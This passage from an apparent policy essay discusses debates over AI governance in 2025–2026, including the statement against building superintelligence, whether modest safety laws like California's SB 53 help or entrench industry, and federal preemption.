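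Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports Kokotajlo's recollection along with a reader's objection that no technology, from fire to cellphones, has ever met the Statement's two conditions. That is mostly true, but countries have occasionally asked their citizens whether to use a technology. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear power station their government had already built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened.

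The demand for prior consent may conflict less with the staged approach than it seems to. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads it as forbidding only work that might plausibly produce superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On this reading, legislators could build a mandate in stages for existing kinds of model and require a vote before anyone went beyond them. But it is hard to know where to set that limit. The Statement describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release refers to "most" tasks, a threshold a model would reach sooner.

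### Whether to support modest laws

People who worry about frontier AI also disagree about tactics. Some think modest laws build the knowledge and institutions a government would need in order to refuse permission later. Others fear that such laws will settle the matter in the industry's favour.

The Future of Life Institute evidently sees no conflict, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal safety rules in February 2026, four months after the Statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the Statement, prefers practical, incremental work instead. He argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with dangerous powers. He also could not see how existing research could continue under a rule that lasted until someone had proved safety. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined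 "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz also supports incremental work, but he doubts it will be enough and does not want it to crowd out bolder demands.

Mowshowitz also acknowledges that bold demands can backfire. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed. He now thinks that was a mistake, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who raises the dangers of advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

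On the other side, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues against "settling for the watered-down version in SB 53". The essay responds to Anthropic's decision in the spring of 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic made that decision alone. The essay proposes letting regulators test models and pause their release, and mentions licensing large training runs as another option. The pause power by itself would not have prevented that summer's break-ins, because it would not cover training or testing.

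Those who fear entrenchment can point to what OpenAI's blueprint calls "reverse federalism": states pass similar laws, Congress adopts their common core, and the federal law then overrides the states. Modest state laws would become the model for a federal law that prevents stronger ones. MacCleery says the tobacco industry and the gun lobby used the same method, complaining about a patchwork of state rules while making sure that the federal substitute did little. Khan adds that Congress can override state laws immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them may take years to develop. Under the blueprint, the federal evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

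California's experience so far favours the supporters of modest laws, since SB 53 did not stop legislators from proposing a moratorium. But the Hugging Face attack probably changed legislators' mood more than the statute did.

Much depends on whether a modest law overrides other laws, because one that does may take more power from the public than its disclosure duties add. Encode has acted in line with this distinction, sponsoring SB 53 but criticising Anthropic's draft federal bill.
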